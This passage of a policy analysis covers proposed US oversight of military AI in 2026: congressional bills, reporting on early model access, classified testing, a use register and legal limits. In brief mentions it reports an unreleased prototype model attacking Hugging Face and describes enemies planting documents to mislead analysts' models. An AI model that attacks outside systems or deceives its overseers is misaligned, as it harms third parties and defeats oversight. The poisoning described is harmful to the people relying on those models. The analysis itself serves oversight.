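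Bessent's version would be the broadest check on paper, because it would cover planning software as well as weapons and include unreleased models. But neither country has described how the other could verify it, and "human control" is vague enough to fit very different practices. The Pentagon could argue that a system is under human control if AI acts and a person monitors it, as in the new targeting doctrine. The statements may still give negotiators a starting point, since each country has now publicly accepted the principle.

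### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in the summer of 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Some are stand-alone bills, and two are versions of the annual defence bill. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so it gives AI rules their best chance of becoming law. Liang says the Senate Armed Services Committee's version largely follows the Coons-Reed bill.

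Two of the stand-alone bills are Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* and Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026). Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) covers a third, from Don Beyer and two other House members.

| Bill | What it would cover | Main requirement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | Autonomous weapons and some other military AI | Reviews, realistic tests and a record of failures and near misses | The Coons-Reed text exempts systems that are not weapons |
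| House defence bill | Autonomous and AI-enabled systems | The Pentagon rewrites its own policy within a year | It leaves most of the detail to the Pentagon |
| Gillibrand | Autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting, and cyber operations | Senior approval, and notice to Congress 15 days before use | The notice concerns a category of use, not each model |
| Schiff | Weapons that use AI to recommend or rank targets | Design and safety requirements | It may miss planning software separate from the weapon |
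| Beyer and others | AI weapons and AI-generated targets | Human approval, and a check against a source other than AI | The other source may be wrong |

The Minab strike shows why the last gap matters. A non-AI check against the outdated intelligence database would have confirmed the school as a target. The rule would work better if it required recent evidence, such as a new satellite image.

Gillibrand's bill comes closest to covering unreleased models. It would give a company that supplies a frontier model to the Pentagon seven days to report worrying behaviour it had not already disclosed, such as deception or a large increase in hacking ability. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the Armed Services Committees. The requirement would apply to any model the company develops, including those it has not delivered. OpenAI's unreleased prototype, which attacked Hugging Face in July,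 would probably have triggered a report.

Congress had not agreed on any of these rules by early December. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate never voted on its own version, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise (Greenberg Traurig). The final text was due within days, but whether it included the Senate's AI rules was not yet public (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The bill expires if Congress does not pass it by 3 January. Reed, who co-wrote the Senate's AI rules, would then be in line to lead the committee that drafts a new bill.

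### Reports to Congress on early access

None of the bills would clearly require the government to report when an agency gets a model before the public does. A useful report would give the date the agency received it, the date of public release, and whether the agency used the model for testing, defence or operations.

The best argument against this is the need for secrecy. If a foreign government learned that the NSA had a new model that was good at finding flaws, it could patch its systems sooner. Every extra reader also makes a leak more likely.

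But the intelligence committees already receive secrets at least as sensitive, including reports on covert operations, and a report that arrives after an operation cannot delay it. Gillibrand's bill similarly allows for emergencies by letting the Pentagon notify Congress up to 48 hours after first use. The waiver reports that NSPM-11 requires may already provide some of the paperwork, and sending the committees copies would take almost no work. The public would still not see the reports, so their value would depend on whether committee members understood them and were willing to act.

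### Independent tests on classified networks

Before soldiers rely on a model, independent testers could try it on realistic secret material. The main drawback would be delay. In a January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth said that the risks "of moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He has a point when the new model is much better, since soldiers have to keep using the old one while they wait.

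How much this matters depends on how long the tests take. If a model is useful for three months, two weeks of testing uses up about 15% of that time, but six months of testing uses up all of it. Testers could examine each new kind of use thoroughly, then repeat a shorter set of cases whenever the supplier changes the model. CAISI's agreements with the laboratories already allow tests in classified settings, although CAISI lacks staff.

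The Coons-Reed bill would assign the reviews before development and fielding to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who is also responsible for getting AI to the military quickly. The operational testing office would be a more independent reviewer, but it no longer has enough people.

### A public register of uses

A register could list which models the military uses and for what, but this information could help an enemy. If an enemy knew that US analysts relied on a particular model, it could get a copy or a similar model, look for blind spots, and plant documents that mislead the analysts' model.

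The Pentagon could reduce this risk by listing suppliers and broad types of use, and by publishing version numbers only after it has replaced a model. It has already named the eight companies on its classified networks, so a list of suppliers would reveal little new. Keeping records should not be a great burden, because Pentagon software teams have had to record the models, versions and important datasets they use to write or test code since September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Similar records for planning and targeting would let investigators establish which model wrote a brief.

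The safest public register would also be the least informative, because the public could not learn from an entry such as "planning support" whether a model had formatted a map or proposed the target. For the most sensitive uses, a detailed record that only auditors can read is probably more useful than a vague public one.

### Limits in law

Congress could write limits on autonomous force and surveillance into law, so that they no longer depend on a supplier's contract or Pentagon policy. The usual objection is that a law may become outdated quickly and bind US forces while rivals do as they like. For example, the crew of a ship attacked by hundreds of drones may not have time to approve each shot.

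The Coons-Reed bill already deals with that example by exempting supervised systems that shoot down incoming weapons. Basumallik and colleagues suggest making rules that might age badly expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them. The bill's other limits on autonomous force are also loose. Apart from a ban on using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, it mainly repeats the Pentagon's own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Putting that standard into law would stop a future defence secretary from dropping it but would not make it much clearer.

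The need for speed is a weaker objection to limits on surveillance, because agencies rarely need to search years of Americans' records within seconds. Intelligence agencies could object that they would lose leads. A search of travel and phone records might reveal a foreign agent whom nobody yet suspects, and an agency cannot get a warrant for someone it has not identified. Supporters of a limit can reply that this argument would justify searching everyone's records all the time.

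Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the Senate draft as banning the use of AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States. The Coons-Reed text is much weaker: it requires a warrant but exempts activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". This exception would still allow the bulk analysis of legally obtained records that worried Amodei. To change that, Congress would have to decide which legally obtained records an agency may combine and when it may search them in bulk.
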